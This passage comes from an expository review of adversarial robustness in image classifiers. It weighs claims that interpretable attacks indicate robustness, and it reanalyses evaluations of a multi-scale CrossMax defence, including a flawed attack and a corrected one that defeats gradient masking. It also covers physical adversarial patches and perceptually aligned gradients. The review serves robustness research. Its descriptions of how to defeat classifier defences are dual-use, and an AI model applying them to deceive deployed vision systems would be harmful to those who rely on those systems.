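| Squares 1 pixel wide | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
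| Squares 2 pixels wide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Squares 4 pixels wide | 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Squares 8 pixels wide, or uniform | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 85 |

Broad patterns therefore grow up to 85 times as fast as the finest ones. In a search that stops after 50 or 100 steps, the fine patterns have little time to build up.

This steers the search but doesn't rule out any of the noise-like attacks on an ordinary classifier. The full-resolution component keeps the factor from falling below 1, so the search can still stop only where g is zero. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to drawing the patterns that networks respond to, calls this technique preconditioning. Preconditioning changes how fast the search moves in each direction, and so which minimum it reaches, but "it does not change what the minimums are".

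The same arithmetic explains the spectrum. Suppose the attacker uses every resolution r from 1 to 224 pixels, and the gradient contains a wave with f cycles across the image. Only components at least about 2f pixels wide can represent the wave, and each multiplies its amplitude by roughly (224/r)². When f is small, these factors add up to about 224²/(2f). The wave's amplitude is therefore scaled in proportion to 1/f, and its power in proportion to 1/f². So even if the gradient had equal power at every frequency, a single step would produce a perturbation whose spectrum falls off roughly as a photograph's does.

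Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that the pixel values in their components shrink roughly as 1/r, which fits this. A noise-like gradient would produce the same pattern, because the sum of (224/r)² independent random numbers has a typical size of 224/r.

It also helps settle the conflict between the paper's text and the caption that likens these attacks to white noise. The caption also contrasts them with "standard noise-like attacks", which would make little sense if both had the spectrum of white noise. Fort and Whitaker later measured a slope of about −2 for images made in nearly the same way, so the text is almost certainly right and the caption wrong. But a slope of −2 is poor evidence that the classifier has learned what photographs look like, because summing the resolutions would tend to produce it anyway.

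The arithmetic can't explain why the broad patterns form an apple and not a blotch. The steering makes the search follow the coarse part of the gradient, and that part has to come from the model. Ordinary classifiers respond to coarse patterns people can recognise, which is a real discovery, and Fort and Whitaker's talk of hidden generative knowledge seems fair to that extent.

Random shifts also favor broad shapes over fine patterns. If the image can shift by up to five pixels both horizontally and vertically, it can land in 121 positions. A one-pixel checkerboard keeps its sign in 61 of these and reverses in 60, so if the network's sensitivity is tied to the pixel grid, almost all of the pattern's average effect cancels. *Feature Visualization* traces some of the checkerboard patterns in gradients to layers that skip or pool pixels, an example of this sensitivity. A broad shape hardly changes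 when it moves by five pixels. Random noise also hides fine patterns more than broad ones, because a network can average the noise away over a large area.

This complicates the comparison between the three models. The multi-scale classifier has the attacker's aids built in, since any gradient taken through it passes through random noise, random shifts and four resolutions. If shrinking averages blocks of pixels and the network is equally sensitive to all four copies, a uniform pattern gets a contribution from each copy and a one-pixel checkerboard from only one, a ratio of 4 to 1. That is much smaller than 85 to 1, but it applies at each of the 400 steps. The standard ResNet152 and Wang's model have no such stages, and the procedure that Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe doesn't add them. A fairer test would attack all three models with the same noise, shifts and resolutions. Until someone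 runs it, nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from what the networks learned and how much from how the attacker searched.

### Recognisable attacks on fragile models

Other researchers have also produced recognisable changes with ordinary networks, without using Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a photograph to strengthen the response of InceptionV1, a standard ImageNet classifier, to a chosen class. The method represents the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, averages each step over 16 random crops with added noise, and penalises changes that take the image too far from the original. According to the paper, earlier methods of this kind needed either an adversarially trained model or a separate image generator to get convincing results.

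For the same classifier, the changes look very different depending on how the penalty measures distance. When it compares pixels, the changes are faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like a classic adversarial perturbation. If it instead compares activations in an early layer of the network, the changes are concentrated in the regions that matter, and people can recognise them.

*Feature Accentuation* also tests whether these images just fool the network in a different way, by correlating the network's inner activations for pairs of images. The altered images matched natural photographs of the target class more closely than the photographs matched one another, while conventional visualisations did not. So the recognisable changes seem to work by activating the same features that real photographs activate.

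Most of these papers present selected examples, which don't show how often the method fails. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) give some idea in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They applied Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3, an ordinary vision-language model, for more than 100 concepts. For each concept, they took the model's activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and searched for an image that produced similar activations there. They then asked GPT-5 to name what the image showed.

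At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. The questions named the category, so guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues add that people can recognise their images for many concepts, but not reliably. The images were made to match an inner layer rather than to raise a class score, so the rates may not carry over to attacks on classifiers. Still, they suggest that with the aids, recognisable pictures are common but not guaranteed.

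When someone attacks an ordinary classifier pixel by pixel, the attacks look like noise and the classifier isn't robust, which fits the hypothesis. If the attacker instead builds each attack by summing images at different resolutions, the attacks on the same classifier become recognisable even though it is still not robust, which refutes the hypothesis. How a model's attacks "typically" look depends partly on the attacker, but the hypothesis as stated mentions only the model.

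A picture of a volcano that CLIP matches with "volcano" doesn't seem to be an attack, since the model is right. The same reasoning applies to the pear that became two apples. If pictures made with a huge budget don't count against the hypothesis when they come from a fragile model, they shouldn't count for it when they come from a robust one.

A better reply is that "typically" refers to a search without aids. The counterexamples from ordinary classifiers then no longer count against the hypothesis, but it must explain what counts as an unaided search for a model that has noise, shifts and resolutions built in. It might be more useful to ask how hard it is to find a noise-like attack when the attacker wants one. For an ordinary classifier it is easy. For the multi-scale classifier, an attacker could use only fine patterns, or penalise coarse ones, and see whether the attack still succeeds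 within 8/255. Repeated failure would support Fort and Lakshminarayanan's inference that noise-like attacks are much harder to find, in a way that more pictures of recognisable apples cannot.

### Attacks that had to survive being moved and resized

Researchers had seen attacks become recognisable several years earlier, when they tried to fool classifiers in the physical world. An ordinary adversarial image is fragile. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, started with a picture of a cat that an attack had made a classifier label as a desktop computer, and found that enlarging it by as little as 0.2% restored the correct label. The remedy was to optimise over many views at once. If t is a random transformation, such as a zoom, rotation or shift, the attacker looks for the image x that maximises

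E[log P(target | t(x))],

the average log-probability of the target class over all the transformations, while keeping the change within a budget.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of this method to design a sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster". They averaged over photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, and in one version over five networks. The sticker covers part of the scene, so it has no perturbation budget.

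Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, noticed that attacks designed to work under many transformations sometimes look more meaningful to people. The cat image altered to be classified as a computer had features that looked like computer parts, and the sticker had features of a toaster. They took this as a hint that such attacks might influence people too, and went on to test the idea. Requiring an attack to fool several networks may have a similar effect. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations made for many networks brings out features people recognise.

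Attacks that had to work in many views sometimes came to resemble their targets, but not always, so they give the all-scales claim some support. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) describes an imperceptible change to a picture of a tabby cat that made a classifier label it an oil filter at every zoom from one to five times. For a later version of the paper, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. The classifier's other labels were often "revolver" or "holster", so the perturbation evidently contained features the network associated with guns, although people still clearly saw a turtle.

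The cat is not a direct counterexample, because zooming in enlarges fine detail, while the coarse copies in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-scale classifier remove it. Athalye and Sutskever also optimised an image against five fixed zoom levels, which is closer to that classifier's design. The image fooled the classifier they attacked at those five levels but not at the levels in between. An attack can therefore work at a few chosen scales without working at scales in general, and the multi-scale classifier uses four.

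The resemblance to a toaster also doesn't fully explain why Brown and colleagues' sticker works. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, fooled the networks far less often than the sticker did at the same size. Brown and colleagues then trained stickers to stay close to a tie-dye peace sign, so that people would notice them less, and these kept much of their effectiveness. Traces of a toaster may remain in the tie-dye, but the attacker still had a good deal of freedom over how the sticker looked, even though it had to work across many positions, sizes and backgrounds.

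## Attack tests of the multi-scale classifier

Attacks within the usual budget of 8/255 test the multi-scale classifier more directly than pictures made with a budget sixteen times as large. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. A small amount of adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. The top RobustBench models at the time scored 73.71% and 42.67% after adversarial training with 300 million and 50 million extra synthetic images, respectively.

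Later attacks lowered those estimates to about 11% and 14%, although Fort disputes whether all of those attacks should count as failures. Had the original figures been correct, the classifier would have been an excellent example for the hypothesis, with recognisable attacks and near-record robustness after a few epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

### What the 2024 figures measured

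The main figures come from the largest version of the defence, which uses CrossMax first to combine the layers of each network into a self-ensemble, and then to combine three self-ensembles from separate training runs. The table gives robust accuracy without adversarial training, counted in three ways.

| Model | Images tested | Attacked images fed back in | After the first attack | After both attacks |
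|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: multi-resolution network | 128 | 41.44% | 32.81% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10: self-ensemble | 128 | 53.12% | 50.00% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10: three checkpoints | 128 | 67.97% | 61.72% | 59.38% |
| CIFAR-10: three self-ensembles | 128 | 71.88% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100: multi-resolution network | 128 | 25.00% | 21.88% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100: self-ensemble | 512 | 46.29% | 34.77% | 30.08% |
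| CIFAR-100: three checkpoints | 128 | 47.66% | 39.06% | 37.50% |
| CIFAR-100: three self-ensembles | 512 | 48.16% | 40.63% | 37.32% |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. It runs two gradient attacks in sequence, averaging each gradient over several random draws of the model's noise. The first attack increases the ordinary training loss, and the second lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest score of any other class. AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if either attack fools the model, so the last column is closest to what the leaderboard reports.

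The headline figures use a more lenient count. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed the attacked images back into the classifier and counted how many it labelled correctly. Rechecking would make no difference for a model without randomness, but the multi-scale classifier adds random noise to its input, so an image that fooled it once may get the right label the next time.

Most of the reported lead depends on using the lenient count rather than the strict one, which the leaders' figures use. The lenient count has some merit, because a randomised classifier sometimes mislabels even a clean image by chance, and it seems harsh to credit the attacker for that. But an attacker who can submit an image several times needs to get lucky only once. By the strict count, the best version without adversarial training scores 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100, against the leaders' 73.71% and 42.67%. Light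 adversarial training raises its scores to 72.65% and 43.04%, about a point behind the leader on CIFAR-10 and less than half a point ahead on CIFAR-100.

The samples are also small. A score of 71.88% on 128 images means 92 correct answers, and chance could easily move that score by eight points in either direction. It differs from the CIFAR-10 leader's score by about two images. The main CIFAR-100 results are steadier because they used 512 images, with a stated uncertainty of 2.65 points on the 48.16% score. The largest test used 1,024 images, on a ResNet18 that Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch to show that the method doesn't depend on a pretrained network. The network scored 64.06% by the lenient count and 44.53% by the strict one.

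Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute about 40 points of the CIFAR-10 result to multi-resolution input, another 10 to combining layers and 20 to combining three self-ensembles. But in the strict count, the multi-resolution network scores only 22% by itself, combining its layers adds 22 points, and combining three self-ensembles adds 25. So more than two thirds of the final figure comes from ensembling with CrossMax.

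The result for three checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, is hard to believe as a measure of real robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used CrossMax to combine copies of the multi-resolution network from its last three epochs, without using the inner layers. On CIFAR-10, the strict count rose from 22% to 59%. Copies saved an epoch apart are nearly the same network and should make nearly the same mistakes, so an attack that fools one will usually fool the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found the gain somewhat surprising. It would be less surprising if CrossMax made the attacks fail without removing the mistakes.

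The randomised version of AutoAttack would have had trouble detecting this because it leaves out the suite's gradient-free attack, which is the most likely to succeed when gradients are misleading. However, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the full suite while developing the method.

### An attack that exceeded its budget

In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr responded with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once: Ensemble Everything Everywhere Is Not Robust*, which they later revised and retitled. In the first version, they reported that an adaptive attack reduced the classifier's robust accuracy to nearly zero.

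Fort tried to reproduce this with his own code, which kept track of the size of each perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the other group's code and found the reason. Their attack ran projected gradient descent for up to 20 rounds, and each round started from the image that the previous round had produced. Within a round, the code correctly kept the change below 8/255, but it measured the change from that round's starting image instead of the original photograph. If xₙ is the image after n rounds, the code enforced

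‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖∞ ≤ 8/255, which only guarantees ‖xₙ − x₀‖∞ ≤ 8n/255.

After 20 rounds, the perturbation could reach 160/255. When Fort ran the code, the perturbation reached 15.8/255 by the second round, 23.6/255 by the third and about 30.5/255 by the fourth. One image he shows had changed by 83/255. A perturbation of 160/255 can erase any photograph, so a classifier's failure at that level has no bearing on its robustness.

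Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. Fort published his note about it in January 2025.

### The corrected attack

The revised paper appeared in February 2025, with Schlarmann and the designers of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein, as additional authors. With perturbations properly limited to 8/255, Zhang and colleagues still reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100.

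The tests used 100 images from each dataset, which leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Eleven correct answers in 100 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 6% and 19%, and fourteen with one between about 9% and 22%. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the 2024 results, so the small samples can't explain the drop.

The error in the first version is a good reason to check the second one carefully, but it isn't evidence against the corrected numbers. A valid attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy even if its designers made mistakes earlier. To verify each successful attack, one only needs to check that the perturbation stays within 8/255 and that the classifier gives the wrong answer, repeating the second check a few times because of the noise.

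### Why the standard attacks missed so much

Zhang and colleagues trace the discrepancy to gradient masking. They plotted how the loss changes as an image moves slightly in different directions and found a spiky surface. A gradient gives the slope at a single point. On a smooth surface, that slope stays roughly accurate for some distance, but on a spiky one it may change before the attacker has taken a full step.

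They also ran a unit test for attacks, which modifies the network slightly so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the attack. A good attack should succeed nearly every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. If an attack misses 40% of adversarial examples, a completely fragile classifier would appear to have a robust accuracy of about 40%. The miss rate may differ on the unmodified classifier, but an error of this size could explain much of the 2024 result.

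The spikes have two likely causes in the design, the random noise and CrossMax. The classifier adds different noise to the image each time the attacker computes a gradient. Each gradient therefore has a part common to all draws, which the attacker wants, and a part specific to that draw, which is useless on the next. Averaging over n independent draws leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the other by a factor of √n. If the useless part is ten times as large as the useful one, the attacker needs 100 draws to make them equal.

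CrossMax causes a different problem, which more draws may not cure. Let ẑₗ,c be layer l's score for class c after CrossMax has subtracted that layer's highest score. In a self-ensemble that uses the third-highest score, the final score for the class is

Y_c = (third-highest ẑₗ,c over the layers) − (highest ẑₗ,c over the layers).

At any given image, the gradient of a class's score depends on just two layers. In a network with 54 layers, it carries no information about the other 52, even if several of them are close to changing their predictions. A small step can also change which layer ranks third, and the gradient switches abruptly to a different layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker".

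Zhang and colleagues averaged over the randomness and replaced CrossMax with an ordinary mean over the 54 layers. The mean weights every layer equally, so its gradient reflects all of them at once and doesn't jump when two layers swap ranks. This exposed a much smoother underlying surface, whose gradient an attacker could follow. AutoAttack's randomised version also averages over random draws, but it leaves CrossMax in place.

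An attacker can legitimately use a substitute like this as long as they test the resulting perturbation on the real classifier. The mean only helps the search, so it can be somewhat inaccurate and still lead to a successful attack.

Other defences that select values by rank have had similar trouble. k-Winners-Take-All, which is near the bottom of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%, but a stronger evaluation, mainly 30 restarts of the gradient-free attack, reduced that to 7.40%. This 11-point correction is the largest such correction in the table, while the correction for the multi-scale classifier on CIFAR-10 was about 51 points.

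### The original test for masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for gradient masking by varying how a self-ensemble, trained on CIFAR-100 with light adversarial training, combined its layers. They reasoned that if the final step of CrossMax, which picks one of the highest scores, were hiding gradients, replacing it with a mean should make robust accuracy collapse.

| Subtractions used | Second-highest score | Mean |
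|---|---|---|
| None | 46.88% | 40.62% |
| Each predictor's highest score | 46.88% | 48.44% |
| Each class's highest score | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| Both, in the CrossMax order | 57.81% | 39.06% |
| Both, in the reverse order | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With both subtractions in the right order, switching to a mean lowered accuracy by about 19 points, to 39%. A plain mean with no subtractions did about as well, at 40.62%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that accidental gradient masking was very unlikely.

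The result is evidence that CrossMax isn't the only thing stopping the standard attacks. It doesn't rule out gradient masking, because every model in the comparison still adds random noise and shifts the image. If those steps also obstruct gradients, the figure can stay high without CrossMax. The drop from 57.81% to 39.06% is roughly what one would expect if CrossMax were hiding some adversarial examples and the noise others.

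Adversarial training gives a network some real robustness, so part of the 40% may be genuine. It is very unlikely that all of it is, because the most heavily trained model in the world reached only 42.67% on the same dataset, and this one was trained on single-step attacks for a few epochs. The sample was probably also small, since every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 or 128 images.

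The main difference from the later evaluation is that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a new classifier with a mean in it and ran the standard attack on that, while Zhang and colleagues used the mean to find perturbations for the existing classifier. Only the second procedure can reveal adversarial examples that CrossMax had made hard to find.

### An earlier case: ME-Net

ME-Net, the earlier defence with interpretable gradients but low robustness, randomly deletes some of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by assuming the image has a simple overall structure. It then classifies the reconstruction.

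Like the multi-scale classifier, ME-Net passes the image through a random process that removes fine detail. Gradients through this process will therefore emphasize broad patterns, and could look meaningful whether or not the network has stopped making mistakes. The same randomness makes a single gradient unreliable, which weakens ordinary attacks. So one design choice may produce both the recognisable pictures and the inflated robustness figures, without either causing the other.

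This mechanism is only a conjecture, and the evidence comes from only two defences. Still, it suggests that when a defence randomises its input and attacks on it look meaningful, their appearance shouldn't increase confidence in its robust accuracy until someone has attacked it with the randomness averaged out.

### Fort's reply

In his note, Fort disputes the near-zero figure but doesn't defend the original ones. He ran an adaptive attack, with the budget enforced, on a self-ensemble that combines predictions from all 54 layers of ResNet152. He considers this ensemble much stronger than the model in the November paper, which came from a quick public demonstration notebook of his. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the new attack was more than 20%, a result he calls preliminary.

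If "more than 20%" means only slightly more, this is less than half the 46% reported in 2024 for a single self-ensemble and not far from the 14% in the corrected paper. The models differ, and a true rate slightly above 20% would be within the sampling error of 14 images in 100. Both numbers are upper bounds, so a better attack could lower Fort's as well. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the problem than the titles of their papers suggest.

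Fort also argues that if a change within 8/255 can alter an image's true label, it is unfair to score a model as fooled for changing its answer to match. He found that successful attacks on the stronger model "not infrequently" changed what people saw. In his two examples, a house became a road and the sea became a mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes agreed with the model.

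This is right about individual images, but its effect on the total depends on how many images it applies to. One self-ensemble had a clean accuracy of 65.71% on CIFAR-100. If the model that Zhang and colleagues attacked was about as accurate, their attack fooled it on roughly 52 images in 100. Bringing it level with the leader's 42.67% would mean no longer counting about 29 of those as errors, more than half. The same allowance would have to apply to the leader, since some attacks on it may also change what people see.

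Excusing images one at a time is also difficult because robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. Even if one attack makes a photograph of the sea look like a mountain, another may fool the classifier on the same photograph with a perturbation that looks like noise. Excusing the photograph would require showing that every successful perturbation within 8/255 looks like the new class, or at least that a determined search found no exceptions. Neither group's evaluation was designed to do this.

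Zhang and colleagues also found some interpretable perturbations, so the disagreement is about what proportion are interpretable, and a fairly simple experiment could resolve much of it. Researchers could mix all the successful attacks on a few hundred images with the unaltered photographs and ask people who don't know the target to label them. The researchers could then score robust accuracy against people's answers for each attacked image instead of the original labels.

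### Later tests and the current leaderboard

Outside researchers have also examined the defence. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, Jabary (2025) rebuilt the self-ensemble, then switched to the original code once Fort and Lakshminarayanan released it. The reproduction *self ensembling resnet152* is part of the same project, so the two checks aren't independent of each other.

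Jabary tried all eight on/off combinations of three training techniques: adding random noise and distortions, shuffling the order of the resolutions, and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone made the model less robust, while using all three consistently gave the best results. On CIFAR-10, the self-ensemble consistently beat the network's last layer on the difficult cases in tests with single-step attacks, projected gradient descent and geometric patterns laid over the image. But Jabary concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was not attainable without adversarial training.

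Those attacks are weaker than the ones in the corrected paper, which makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile. A weak attack that succeeds still shows a vulnerability, but one that fails doesn't show that the model is robust, so the self-ensemble's advantage over the last layer may be partly an illusion of the kind described above. Jabary couldn't evaluate CIFAR-100 because the model needed graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory, and warns that CIFAR-10 is an easy and unrepresentative case.

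RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables did not list the multi-scale classifier in April 2026. The leaderboard's rules exclude models with random components, which is enough to explain its absence. If it were eligible, it would rank below 93 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries with 11%, and below all 38 CIFAR-100 entries with 14%. Fort's figure of more than 20% would place it just above the lowest CIFAR-100 entry, which has 18.95%. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard tests far more images.

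The leaders had not changed since 2024, with scores of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, appeared to overtake both when it scored 75.28% and 44.78% under AutoAttack. Bunzel quotes the 75.28% as the figure for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. An adaptive attack then replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, much as Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean. MeanSparse's scores fell to 73.10% and 42.25%, and it now ranks second on both lists.

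MeanSparse lost only about two points to an adaptive attack because the network underneath was already robust. The multi-scale classifier, which Zhang and colleagues attacked in a similar way, had a much less robust network underneath. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and colleagues wrote that neural networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

### Consequences for the three claims

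The multi-scale classifier was built to support the hypothesis, but it no longer does. Under the strict wording of the hypothesis, a classifier should be robust if attacks on it typically look interpretable. This classifier is not robust, because attacks make it fail on most of the images it would otherwise get right. If its attacks typically look interpretable, it is therefore a counterexample. A defender can reply that attacks within 8/255 are too mixed to count as typically interpretable, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to this classifier. That reply saves the hypothesis, but it also means the pictures can't be used to support it.

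The looser version, that models with more interpretable attacks tend to be more robust, still has some support, but less than before. The multi-scale classifier's 14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still better than an ordinary network's. But Wang's adversarially trained model, whose pictures were less recognisable, now has about three times that accuracy. In the 2024 figures, the multi-scale classifier was slightly ahead of Wang's model when it combined its layers. Three models are too few to establish or refute a tendency, though.

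The attacks showed that the classifier had little robustness, so they can't test the converse, which concerns robust models. They do remove one piece of apparent evidence for it, because robustness can't be the main reason the generated images were recognisable. The coarse copies, noise and random shifts are more likely causes.

The success of the averaged attack matters more for the all-scales claim than the final percentage does. Averaging over layers lets an attacker push against all of them together, and a perturbation of 8/255 was enough to overcome the defence for most images. This agrees with the rough calculation that fooling several de-correlated groups of layers should take less than twice the perturbation needed to fool one. It counts against the idea that such an attack is so demanding that only a meaningful change would work.

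Knowing which layers each perturbation fooled would be more decisive. Only a perturbation that looks like noise and moves nearly every layer to the same wrong answer would contradict the hypothesis. An attacker could look for such cases by running each layer's probe on the images that have already fooled the classifier.

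## Training experiments: changing robustness or interpretability and measuring the other

The multi-scale classifier combines several design choices, so its failure under attack doesn't show how interpretability and robustness affect each other. Researchers can study this better by training several versions of a network, changing one of the two properties and measuring the other. Networks trained for robustness have repeatedly been found to have gradients that look meaningful. Networks trained to have meaningful gradients are clearly more robust than ordinary ones, but it is less clear that the meaningful gradients are the cause.

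### Robust training makes gradients look meaningful

The early evidence supported the converse. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted input gradients for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones they highlighted edges and other features that people notice, without any smoothing. Tsipras and colleagues then ran attacks with very large budgets. Attacks on the ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the originals, while attacks on the robust ones often produced images that people could take for another class. On CIFAR-10, these attacks used an L2 budget of 4.7, fifteen times the training budget.

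Gradients like these are perceptually aligned: following them towards a class draws features that people recognise as that class.

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to show why robust training changes which features a classifier relies on. One strong feature, always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are only weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. Their average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinarily trained classifier relies on them. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes that average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, so a robust classifier has to rely on it and accept 95% accuracy.

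Tsipras and colleagues expect robust networks to be closer to human vision because people, too, ignore small changes to pixels. That is plausible, but a network can be insensitive to these changes without responding to the features people notice. Salvatore and colleagues' network with 43% robust accuracy may be an example, since the images they generated from noise with it were unrecognisable.

Another worry was that aligned gradients might be a quirk of adversarial training, which relies on the network's own gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with a second route to robustness, randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times and averages the network's predictions:

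f̂(x) = E[f(x + n)], where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

A perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the collection of noisy images, so it barely changes the average. This gives a guarantee. If the top class has average probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A better attack can't overturn this, as it can an ordinary robust accuracy figure. The one uncertainty is that the classifier has to estimate the averages from a finite sample.

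Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with σ = 0.5 and attacked it with an L2 budget of 40. The resulting images resembled the target classes, as they did for an adversarially trained network. More noise tended to produce one coherent object, while less noise scattered parts of the object around the image.

The second route depends partly on how the attacker searches. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average over noisy copies of the image (Kaur and colleagues used 20), and averaging over noise also helps produce recognisable pictures from ordinary models. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw only a hint of structure when noise was the only aid they used in attacking CLIP. Kaur and colleagues' network was also trained on noisy images, so it had to learn patterns that survive noise.

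The converse has held up well since then. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured how closely the locations of large gradients match the edges in photographs. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the correlation was −0.45 for an ordinary network and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. Engineers now use this effect. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) adversarially trains a classifier so that its gradients can guide an image towards a chosen class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images and a different network to classify them.

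The link between robustness and interpretability has limits. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), robust features in some kinds of data don't match the patterns people perceive. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also describes "excessively robust" image models, which are so robust that their gradients no longer look meaningful.

### Training for meaningful gradients

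The hypothesis needs evidence in the other direction, and Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, designed an experiment to provide it. They trained networks on unaltered images only, with the loss

L = L_class + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))].

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second term, fₜ is the network's score for class t, and g(x, t) is a target gradient, the direction in which image x should change to look more like class t. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, and the penalty depends only on their directions. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

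Nobody knows the right target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three have the form g(x, t) = rₜ − x, which points from the image x towards a representative rₜ of the class. The representative was a single arbitrary training photograph, the average of all the class's photographs, or the photograph nearest to x in a sample from the class.

The fourth came from a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. Such a model can estimate which change makes a noisy image more like photographs in general, and which makes it more like photographs of frogs. By Bayes' rule, subtracting the first from the second leaves the change that makes the image more frog-like:

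∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x).

Ganz and colleagues made these estimates at a medium noise level. With too little noise the two terms are nearly identical, and with too much the result is barely related to the original image.

They first ran large targeted attacks on the trained networks and checked by eye that these produced features of the target classes. They then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet18.

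| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to a single photograph | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to the nearest photograph | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
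| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

AutoAttack is more reliable here than it was for the multi-scale classifier, because the finished network has no random noise or CrossMax to obstruct gradients.

All four kinds of alignment made the network much more robust than ordinary training did, but the best aligned network still fails under L-infinity attack on about 70% of the images it would otherwise get right. Its accuracy under that attack is 24%, compared with 38% for the same architecture with adversarial training. This is about a third of the leaderboard's best score, though the top leaderboard model is much larger and had far more training images. Against L2 attacks, the best aligned network comes within about five points of adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion targets gave 8.24% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 14.63% for adversarial training.

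Alignment did better where training data were scarce. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and STL, a collection of larger photographs, has only 5,000 training images. At a budget of 4/255, the network aligned to the diffusion model reached 43.53% robust accuracy on STL, compared with 28.30% for the adversarially trained network. Adding the alignment loss to an existing form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also raised robust accuracy at 8/255, from 43.54% to 45.78%.

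The best evidence for the looser hypothesis comes from varying λ. Ganz and colleagues trained networks that differed only in this setting, and as λ increased, the attack images looked more like their targets and the networks became more robust.

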